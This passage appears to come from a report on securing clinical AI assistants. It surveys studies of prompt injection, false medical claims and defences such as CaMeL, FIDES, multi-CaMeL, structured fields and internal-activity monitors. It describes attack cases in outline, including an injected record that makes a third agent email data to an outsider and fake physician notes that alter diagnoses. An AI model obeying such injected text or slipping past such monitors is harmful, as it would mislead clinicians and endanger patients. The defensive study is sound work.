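The last design replaces the summary with closed fields, such as a list of symptoms with yes or no beside each. Software can enforce the format through constrained decoding, which excludes any next token that would break it, so the model can't produce a value outside the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this design to keep most of the usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format, and conclude that it "leaves no room for prompt injection in the summary".

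### Wrong values from a permitted list

Closed fields keep injected instructions from reaching whatever reads the summary next, because they can't carry a patient's sentences. But the first model still reads the patient's free text, and an injection there can make it choose the wrong values. A message that clearly describes chest pain could produce a summary with "chest pain: no", and the doctor would then make a sensible diagnosis from incorrect symptoms.

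In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measure the remaining influence in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while open text has no such limit. They suggest that a system might let a one-bit answer from a quarantined model influence a consequential action, since one bit is unlikely to carry an injection. This is reasonable for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request, but in medicine one bit can separate an emergency from a routine appointment. Capping the number of bits limits how much an attacker can communicate, which may have little to do with how much harm results.

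Prompt injection adds little risk if patients can affect only their own summaries, because a patient who wants to hide chest pain can simply deny having it. The risk is greater when the text comes from someone else. If one model reads the patient's answers and an outside letter together, an instruction in the letter can make the model leave out a symptom that the patient described correctly.

The map-reduce pattern can limit this. A clinic could have a separate quarantined model fill in the fields for each source, then have software record chest pain if any source reports it. An instruction in a letter could then add a false symptom but couldn't remove a true one reported by another source. The clinic would have to accept some false alarms. The patient could also check the completed fields before sending them.

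Jacob and colleagues tested a similar arrangement outside medicine. Their shopping assistant never reads product reviews. Instead, a quarantined model gives each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Attack success fell to zero in this case and two others, a calendar assistant and a program that fixes software bugs. No injection redirected the assistants, but a dishonest review can still earn a 10 for support.

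### A history-taking platform with structured records

*A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues, 2026) describes Symptio, a prototype from the University of Žilina in Slovakia that also turns a patient's free text into a structured record. It is designed for the waiting room, where a conversation model asks the patient follow-up questions until it has completed the record. The record follows three standard checklists covering the main symptom, the other organ systems, and background such as allergies and medicines. A translation model then turns the record into a medical history for the doctor without ever reading the patient's original messages.

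This would block injected instructions if the record contained only closed fields, but some of its fields hold open text. In the published example, the site of the pain is "right lower abdomen" and the allergy is "penicillin". Software checks that each field exists and has the right data type, and gives the model two chances to correct an invalid record. Any sentence in a text field would pass this check, and the developers did not use constrained decoding. An instruction that the conversation model copied into the main complaint could therefore reach the translation model. A hospital could close most of these gaps with a numeric pain scale, a list of body sites and drug codes.

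Zaitseva and colleagues tested accuracy but ran no attacks. The system's record fully matched the reference answer for 87 of 100 simulated patients. The system missed or misplaced 35 of 2,400 expected items and added 23 unsupported ones. One record omitted a pain score of 8 out of 10, and another listed a low-grade fever for a patient who had denied having one. The researchers rated 28 of the 58 errors as medium severity and none as high. They wrote the scenarios themselves with help from a language model, and no independent clinicians checked the results, so real patients may be harder for the system.

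### CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia

Most measurements of confined designs come from AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack) and places injections in the material the tools return.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a Python program. A special interpreter runs the program, sends untrusted text to a quarantined model, and records where every value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check the call against a policy, such as a rule that private data may go only to people with permission to read it. Without such a policy, an injection that can't add a step might still change the contents or the recipient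 of an email the program was always going to send.

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, gives the planning model more freedom. Software labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. Untrusted results go into variables. The planner may read these variables, but its whole context then counts as untrusted, and the software blocks any consequential action. The table shows results with GPT-4o, with task completion measured when no attack was present.

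| Design | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks stopped the remaining attacks, and in most settings the variables reduced how much those checks interfered with tasks. The full system still completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent, especially in banking and on Slack. Some of this loss is intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because the model confused its variables. A stronger model helped, and completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1.

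The zeros also depend on what counts as an attack. Costa and colleagues reviewed the successes AgentDojo recorded and excluded some, including attacks that changed text without changing the agent's actions. That is fair for an assistant whose main danger is a wrongful payment, but changed text is the main danger when an assistant writes clinical notes. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Hauke and colleagues' injections similarly made a model leave out a kidney cancer.

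Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier designs of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider this comparison unfair because it sets a secure agent working alone against an undefended one that would need a person to approve its risky actions. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the planner which actions the policy will block, so it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

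On a second benchmark, which uses simulated websites, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. The tasks were easy to protect, though, because the agent had to post a comment or vote for a post and never needed to read the untrusted text to decide what to do.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all treat the user's input as trusted, so they do not protect against direct injection. A clinic would have to label the patient's answers as untrusted data, as with Meta-SecAlign.

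It would also need to keep the parts that provide the guarantee. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified "CaMeL-style" defence that kept only a gate on the agent's commands, with rules derived from the user's request. This defence did not distinguishably reduce attack success across five models. The researchers say this result applies only to their adaptation, which lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which of CaMeL's components a "CaMeL-style" product contains.

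### Instructions that pass between agents

A hospital might connect several confined assistants, with one reading records, another sending messages and a third coordinating them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the combination can be insecure even if every assistant runs CaMeL.

In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator follows it, because their privileged models never receive the records. The coordinator then sends a third agent a message containing the summary and a request to send it to the colleague. The third agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model receives the injected instruction and adds a step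 to its program that emails the data to the outsider.

The researchers prove that in any system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can pass results to one another, which is usually the reason for connecting them.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into two parts. One contains the instruction, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other contains the data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL.

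Results varied widely around the average. The attack success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and then to zero, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence. The attacks did not adapt to the defences, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. For a model like GPT-5.5, CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use it than these measurements are.

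On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Planning without seeing the data seems to become easier as models improve.

Stored injection crosses a similar boundary, but months later, when the intake assistant rereads its own note as part of the hospital's record. To prevent this, the hospital would have to save the label "untrusted" with the note, and every system that later reads the note would have to enforce that label.

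### An attack test on a medical report generator

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested confinement on an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. In the original version, a single agent had every tool and all the data, and the software built the prompt from material held in the user's browser. Kearns redesigned the application according to TRiSM (Trust, Risk and Security Management), a framework from the consultancy Gartner.

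The new version divides the work among four agents. A router that sees no patient data decides which of the others to call. One agent searches for the patient's record, and another finds similar X-rays and runs Covid-Net, an image classifier that estimates the probability of Covid-19. The last agent writes the report. The server builds the prompts, software blocks each agent from using tools that are not on its list, and a filter looks for text that resembles known injections.

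Kearns ran 500 attacks on five small commercial models, using invented patients. In the original version of the system, 59 of 100 attacks through the browser succeeded. The redesign removed that route because the server no longer builds prompts from anything the browser holds. The other attacks placed text in the clinical notes or in the X-ray records that the system retrieves.

| Aim of the attack | Original version | Redesign |
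|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through clinical notes | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Change the diagnosis, through X-ray records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The redesign worked well against attacks that needed something outside the report-writing task, and no attack on it disclosed a patient's record. In six of the seven tool attacks it stopped, the model still attempted the call and the software blocked it, which is how confinement should work when the model fails.

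It did almost nothing against false diagnoses introduced through clinical notes. The report-writing agent is supposed to read those notes and state a diagnosis, so the attack needed no extra tool or data. Two attacks written as physicians' notes told the system what probability of Covid-19 to report, and both succeeded on all five models in both versions. The filter missed them because they read like ordinary clinical writing.

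Attacks through X-ray records became less successful. Kearns suggests this may be because, in the redesign, retrieved text reaches the report writer only after the X-ray agent has turned it into a structured result, while the clinical notes arrive unaltered. If this is correct, it supports using structured fields between models. But Kearns did not log how each agent handled the text, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

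The study has other limitations. Kearns ran each attack once per model, was the only judge of the results, and grouped the attacks by aim after seeing the outcomes. Kearns also did not adapt the attacks to the new defences. The original version was unusually weak, so a better-built system would gain less from the same changes.

With the redesign, accuracy across 800 reports without attacks rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler task. The typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report. Cost rose by at most 20% for four of the five models, and by up to 51% for the cheapest.

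Kearns proposes protecting the diagnosis by having software copy Covid-Net's result into the report after the model has finished writing, so that injected text could not change the number. Software would also compare the model's wording with that number and send any disagreement to a person. Nobody has yet tested this proposal. The intake assistant could handle blood results and blood pressure in the same way, because they exist outside the conversation. It could not do this for chest pain, since the patient's description may be the only evidence.

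## False clinical content that contains no instruction

False clinical content, such as a letter that wrongly reports a normal heart trace, contains no instruction. The model weighs it as evidence along with the rest of the context.

A hospital can reject an instruction because of who wrote it, but knowing who wrote a finding doesn't show whether it is true. An outside clinic is the proper source for its own test results and may still get them wrong. Training against injection doesn't solve this either, because it teaches a model to give the same answer with or without the injected text, and a model that treated findings this way would ignore test results.

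### Four false claims in the clinic

The table gives four examples of false content that could reach the clinic's assistant.

| Case | False content | Effect of closed fields | Where a check could find the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken patient | She says she takes no blood thinner, because she knows her warfarin only as "the heart pill" | She ticks "no" instead of typing it | The pharmacy's dispensing record |
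| A patient who lies to obtain a drug | He says ordinary painkillers have failed | He can't invent details, but can tick "tried, no effect" | The dispensing record, or his previous doctor |
| An old error copied forward | A suspected lung clot, later ruled out, has become "history of pulmonary embolism" | The error becomes a diagnosis code | The original scan report |
| A forged guideline | A page on ibuprofen lacks its warning about warfarin | None, unless the developer chose the passage in advance | The publisher's copy |

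A filter that removes commands would leave all four untouched, because none contains a command. Sakib and colleagues tried such a filter, PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injected text and then deletes it. It flagged none of the misleading passages they took from two medical benchmarks.

Closed fields limit the lying patient more than the others, because he can't paste in an invented clinical trial or a letter from a made-up specialist.

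Errors in old notes can spread unintentionally. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) studied this with records from 300 hospital admissions. One model rewrote a passage in a note and added a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the record, worded as an open possibility, and another model then summarised the hospital stay. The main summarising model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

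The summaries almost always kept the word "possible" or a similar word, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Correcting one summary would not solve the problem, because the original note stays in the record, where other models can read it.

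Forged guidelines can mislead a model even when it can compare them with the real ones. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 cases, each with an authentic guideline excerpt and an altered copy, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rate was 61.7% when the alteration removed a drug warning and 43.8% when it added a command to override other sources. The order of the excerpts had a larger effect, as models chose whichever came first 72.7% of the time.

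The study's counts for the separate types of alteration add up to 12,002 decisions, more than the models made, so the breakdown is less reliable than the overall rate. Still, the removal of a warning is plausibly hard to notice, because it leaves no false sentence in the text and the reader has to know what is missing.

### Invented details in 300 cases

Models also accept findings that do not exist in medicine. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 simulated cases, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. Six models produced 5,400 answers under three conditions: default settings, a cautionary prompt, and temperature 0 (which makes output as predictable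 as possible). The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail.

Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. The cautionary prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. Members of the same team later tested GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) report that it adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, but in only 7.67% with a cautionary prompt.

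A warning is easy to add, so a clinic should include one. But invented tests are probably the easiest false findings to catch with a warning, because a model that knows medicine can notice that no such test exists. "Normal heart trace" describes a real test with a common result, so a model can't tell from medical knowledge alone that nobody performed it. Another limitation is that the studies counted how often models elaborated on false findings, not how often they gave harmful advice.

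Models can accept false recommendations that appear in realistic notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in which researchers added a false recommendation to real discharge summaries. One such recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it as ordinary guidance.

### MedMisBench

In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured whether false claims change a model's decision. They collected 10,932 medical questions with fixed answer options and had a model write false claims in favour of the wrong options. A claim might be an invented treatment threshold attributed to a guideline. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong once the claim is added.

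A single false claim lowered average accuracy across 11 model configurations from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the attack success rate was 51.5%. Most changed answers moved to the option the claim supported. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on the original questions, at 83.5%, but scored 29.9% with the false claims. GPT-5.4 started at 81.3% and lost about a third of its correct answers. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resistant and both Gemini models less resistant.

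In another version of the experiment, the context held a claim for every option, including a true one for the correct answer. Average accuracy recovered to 70.5%, though 18.7% of the originally correct answers still changed. A false claim seems most dangerous when nothing in the context contradicts it, such as when a letter is the only account of a patient's test.

Success depended heavily on the claim's apparent source. Claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, succeeded 69.5% of the time, unattributed claims 65.2%, and claims framed as a patient's belief only 18.5%. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) found the same pattern on a subset of these questions. It also compared fabricated evidence for a wrong answer with a bare assertion that the answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong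 answer 21% of the time with the fabricated evidence and 49% with the bare assertion.

These figures suggest that mistaken and lying patients are less dangerous than the forged guideline, but they understate the danger from patients because the false claims mainly concern medical rules and how to interpret symptoms. A model has good reason to doubt a patient's opinion about a treatment threshold, but much less reason to doubt her statement that she takes no blood thinner. A model that routinely discounted such statements would be no use for taking a history.

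Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies. A warning that the added context might be false lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points on three models. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a web search tool reduced the rate from 81.5% to 16.1% on a set of especially hard questions, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still failed 40.7% of the time with the same tool. Web search can check general medical rules but not facts about a particular patient, such as whether they take warfarin.

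A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 answers given after a false claim. They rated 34 (38.2%) as wrong, influenced by the claim and potentially seriously harmful. The sample had a higher proportion of wrong answers (75 of 89) than the benchmark as a whole, so 38.2% is not the rate of serious harm across all answers. In a separate check of the questions, reviewers agreed in 84.3% of cases that the original answer was still correct after the claim was added. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be reasonable responses to ambiguous questions.

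### Why agents reading the same record are misled together

One possible safeguard is to have several models discuss a case, in the hope that they will catch each other's mistakes. Sakib and colleagues tested two such systems. MDAgents grades each case by complexity and assigns it to a single clinician agent or to one or more teams. MedAgents has a group of specialist agents discuss the case until they agree. The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B both alone and in MDAgents, but tested only Qwen in MedAgents.

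The main test used 591 questions from MedQA, a collection based on American medical licensing examinations. Each attack added one passage to the end of the record in favour of a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight attacks gave the model instructions. The other six tried to persuade it:

- an invented publication
- a claimed consensus of specialists
- an imitation of an alert from decision-support software
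- a self-described specialist's opinion
- an appeal to logic
- a smooth transition from the case to the wrong answer

Voting works when voters make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each have a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of one another. The chance that at least three are wrong is

P = 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16%

so the vote roughly halves the error rate. If one false note misleads all five together 30% of the time, the vote is also wrong 30% of the time, and the discussion has gained nothing.

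In these systems every agent reads the same record, including the injected passage. Without an attack, most agents in an MDAgents team running on Llama agreed on a wrong answer for about one record in five. With the attack, they did so for almost two thirds of records, nearly always choosing the attacker's answer. MDAgents did slightly better than a single model on Qwen but worse on Llama. MedAgents did better than both on Qwen, though about one attack in five still succeeded.

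### Seven existing defences

Sakib and colleagues compared seven defences against their own method. Three change only the prompt, by adding a warning, repeating the task after the record or enclosing the record in delimiters. Two detectors, PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel, flag suspicious records, which then get no answer. The other two defences are PromptArmor and Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in data. The table shows how often a correct answer changed to the one the attacker wanted, averaged over the eight attacks.

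| Defence | One model, Qwen | MDAgents, Qwen | MedAgents, Qwen | One model, Llama | MDAgents, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 26.8% | 21.7% | 52.2% | 60.9% |
| Written warning | 20.1% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Task repeated | 23.6% | 25.7% | 19.5% | 52.6% | 55.5% |
| Delimiters | 30.3% | 27.8% | 18.4% | 53.6% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 36.3% |
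| DataSentinel | 18.7% | 18.3% | 13.4% | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor | 14.3% | 15.0% | 9.9% | 17.7% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 48.9% | 54.7% |
| Sakib and colleagues' method | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

These averages combine attacks the defences were built to stop with attacks they were not. PromptGuard 2 stopped every attack that contained an instruction, but the six persuasive attacks succeeded exactly as often with it as with no defence. On MDAgents, the attack using a claimed consensus of specialists still succeeded in 31% of cases on Qwen and 44% on Llama with whichever existing defence worked best against it.

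Meta-SecAlign also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. MDAgents answered 81.4% of clean questions correctly on ordinary Llama and 61.9% on Meta-SecAlign. The comparison does not include SecPO, the stronger successor, but SecPO's training also targets injected instructions.

### Checking judgments against findings

Sakib and colleagues noticed that a model that followed an injected passage could usually reject it when asked about it separately. They gave the model the passage and the patient's findings, and it judged the passage unsupported in 84% to 89% of cases. Their defence uses this ability in four steps after the system has given its first answer:

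1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings include symptoms, examination results, test results and medical history. Judgments include diagnoses under consideration, recommendations, instructions and general medical claims. Mixed or unclear sentences count as judgments.
2. A larger model checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
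3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgment with the findings and with its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer, and its prompt tells it to disregard who supposedly made the claim.
4. Software removes the judgments that fail, and the original system answers again. If all of them pass, the first answer stands.

If F is the set of findings and J the set of judgments, the system's second answer comes from

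new record = F ∪ {j in J : F and medical knowledge support j}

In one example, a newborn had been exposed to HIV, and the correct treatment was the preventive drug zidovudine. An injected note claimed that experts recommended reassurance and follow-up, and MDAgents recommended the same. The record also contained the correct judgment that the mother's detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. The check kept this judgment and removed the false note, and MDAgents then recommended zidovudine.

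The first step prevents the injected passage from serving as evidence for itself. When the researchers skipped this step and checked judgments against the whole record, the injected claim of consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

### Results, adaptive attacks and lost advice

The method had the lowest attack success rate on all five systems, and accuracy without an attack stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the undefended system's. On MedMisBench questions, it reduced the attack success rate for MDAgents on Qwen from a range of 25.5% to 36.1% to about 5% or less. It helped less with MPIB's poisoned documents, where the share of MDAgents' answers that were at least moderately harmful fell from 26.5% to 14.1% on Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% on Llama.

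The researchers also tried attacks aimed at individual steps of the defence, such as a recommendation worded as a finding. On 100 cases with Qwen, these succeeded 3% to 14% of the time, compared with 19% to 52% without the defence. An attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

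Most failures occur in the third step. Among records where an undefended system followed the attack, the first step labelled the passage as a judgment in 97%. The second step sent 96% of those records on for checking, and the third rejected the passage in 87% of the records it checked. Multiplying these rates gives an overall detection rate of about 81%, so the defence misses roughly one in five attacks that would have worked without it.

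The defence can also discard good advice. To measure this, the researchers added notes that supported the correct answer. On the hardest MedMisBench questions, MDAgents on Qwen scored 37% with no note, 83% with a true note, and 52% with a true note and the defence. The checking model keeps a judgment only if it can confirm it, so the losses fall on questions where its medical knowledge is weakest. In a clinic, it could delete a specialist's correct advice about a rare disease, where that advice would help the assistant most. Giving the checking model a trusted medical reference might reduce the loss.

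Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The extra steps used about 8,000 tokens per record, or roughly $2 per 1,000 records, and required no training. But they call the small model once per sentence, so a real hospital record would cost more to process than an examination question.

### Fabricated findings

The main objection to this method is that it relies on the findings being correct. It copies them (F) into the new record unchanged and requires every judgment to agree with them. Sakib and colleagues accept that the method does not cover falsified laboratory values, which they say must be checked at the source of the data.

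This excludes most of the clinic's four cases. "I take no blood thinner" and "ibuprofen didn't help" count as findings because a patient reports them. "History of pulmonary embolism" also counts, because the labelling rules treat earlier diagnoses as findings. The method does check the forged guideline's general medical claims, but where the guideline omits a warning, there is no sentence to check.

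A false finding could even lead the checking model to reject a correct conclusion. If a letter wrongly reports a normal heart trace, for example, the model might judge a colleague's correct suspicion of a heart attack to be unsupported. The experiments do not show how often this would happen, because their attackers knew nothing about the patient's findings and the attack worded as a finding was in effect still a recommendation.

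Software can trace some findings to their source. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* with six models that wrote entries in a simulated radiology system. They created 48 cases and made a second version of 43 of them, with a misleading statement in an outside document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. None of the statements contained an instruction. Before saving an entry, the software applied 11 fixed rules to check, for example, that the cited report existed and was current. A language model could then compare the entry with all the available documents.

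In one case, a CT scan showed a lung clot that nobody had yet reported to the treating doctors. The previous day's chest X-ray report mentioned a phone call about a different finding, fluid around the lung. The agent copied that finding into the CT summary and marked it as communicated, which could have suggested that the doctors already knew about the scan. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report was from a different examination.

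Across cases with and without misleading statements, 19.4% of attempts contained at least one error serious enough to affect care immediately. The rules alone lowered this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the rules with the language model lowered it to 13.2%. About two thirds of the blocked entries would not have caused an error. In the misleading versions, agents opened the altered document 83% of the time, whether or not they then made a mistake, and 58% of the false statements they wrote cited that document. Giving agents more documents to read would therefore not have prevented many of the errors.

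For the intake assistant, similar rules could confirm that a heart trace exists before the note reports it. If the trace was recorded at another clinic, the check would need a copy from that clinic.

### Monitoring a model's internal activity

A hospital could also look for signs of manipulation inside the model. Hauke and colleagues did this with the discharge letters in which they had hidden instructions, using a natural-language autoencoder. One of the autoencoder's two models describes the clinical model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the activity.

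The researchers produced a description for every token of the answer, and a separate judge model read the combined descriptions for signs of injection. The judge was not given the letter, so an instruction in the letter could not reach it directly. On Gemma, the judge caught most omissions and rarely flagged clean inputs, but it caught few of the drug promotions that used control tokens in letters.

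Results were similar for omissions on Llama-3.3-70B, where the judge detected 98% of those caused by a disguised style guide and all caused by control tokens. It detected only 34% of drug promotions caused by the style guide. It flagged 12% of those caused by control tokens, the same rate as for clean letters, so it provided no useful warning of them.

The method adds a way to catch a summary that reads well but leaves out a cancer. It needs no retraining, and a developer can cover a new type of attack by adding a clause to the judge's prompt. But it takes a lot of computation, because it requires two passes through the clinical model and a written description of every answer token. A hospital that rents a closed model can't use it without access to the model's internal activity. Hauke and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade it.

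All the injections in the study were instructions, so the results provide little evidence about false clinical content. The judge checked for signs such as suppressed diagnoses, product promotion and obedience to a hidden instruction. A model that accepts a false report of a normal heart trace shows none of these signs. Its internal activity would presumably resemble that of a model reading a true report.

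Linzmayer and Elhadad provide more direct evidence, because the false claims they tested contained no commands. They had a monitoring model read either the final answer or the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. With guidance on what to look for, the monitor caught 78% of one open model's corrupted decisions by reading its trace, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It never caught more than 32% from the answers alone.

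Both figures are probably too high for a real clinic. The researchers developed the guidance on the same data they used for the test, and the monitor had a copy of the case without the false claim, which a hospital would not have. The companies that sell the leading models also withhold the full reasoning trace, so a hospital that rents one of them would have to rely on the answer alone.

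## Risks that remain in the model's output

Even if the clinic's input defences keep every injected instruction and forged finding from reaching the model, the model's note can still do harm. The note may be wrong, other software may act on it or send part of it elsewhere, a later prompt may include it as established fact, and a clinician may make a bad decision because of it. Controls on the output can reduce each of these risks, and they also limit the damage from any injection that the input defences miss.

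### Harmful advice without an attacker

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient when nobody has tampered with the system. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with ten cases in each of ten specialties. Language models proposed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and physicians condensed them into a list of 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (not doing it could cause severe harm).

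A model makes an error if it recommends an action rated 3 or lower, or leaves out one rated 7 or higher. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most serious rating. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a cautious second attempt.

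The latest version of the study, from July 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The table gives results for some of them, from Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*.

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (clinical tool) | 2.9% |
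| OpenEvidence (clinical tool) | 5.1% |
| Glass Health (clinical tool) | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to spot in a plan that otherwise looks sensible.

These percentages assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing, so they are not rates of injury. The grading software also often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without prompting. Every system did better than doing nothing, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist.

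The clinic's assistant writes a note rather than a treatment plan, so its rate could be quite different. Wu and colleagues changed details of each case that should not have affected the advice, and every model's score fell. That result probably does apply to the clinic. Patients with the same illness describe it in very different ways, so the clinic should expect the quality of its notes to vary for no medical reason.

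The clinical tools rely on retrieved documents, so a hospital that buys one should find out who can add documents to its library.

Better prompts help somewhat. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a Mount Sinai experiment in which brief reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, so about three fifths of them remained. In the NOHARM study, asking for complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because the tools' developers had already tuned their instructions.

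### A valid form with a wrong dose

An output schema is a fixed form with closed fields for the model's answer. The clinic could require four fields for each medicine in the note: a drug from the hospital's list, an amount, a unit and a frequency. The schema can also make a field compulsory, which prevents some omissions, although the model can still enter "none".

Suppose a woman takes 3 mg of warfarin every day except Sunday, when she takes 6 mg. She types "3 mg tablets, one a day but two on Sundays". The form has room for only one amount and one frequency, and the model enters "warfarin, 6, mg, once daily". Every field is valid, but the recorded dose adds up to 42 mg a week instead of 24 mg.

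The assistant can't prescribe, but the error can still reach her prescription. If a blood test shows that her warfarin is having too little effect, a doctor might raise the weekly dose by 10%. Raising the figure in the note by 10% gives about 46 mg, nearly twice what she has been taking, and too much warfarin can cause serious bleeding. In this example the schema contributed to the error, because it had no place for the correct answer. The developer could add a field for each day of the week, but only after realising that some patients need it.

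A drug database can check whether a dose is within the usual range and whether two medicines interact. Software can also compare the note with the patient's own dosing record. The table shows how the three checks would handle different errors in this woman's note, assuming she also takes ibuprofen.

| Entry in the note | Schema | Drug database | Her dosing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin 60 mg once daily | Accepts it | Flags the dose and the ibuprofen | Shows a mismatch |
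| Warfarin 6 mg once daily | Accepts it | Accepts the dose, flags the ibuprofen | Shows a mismatch |
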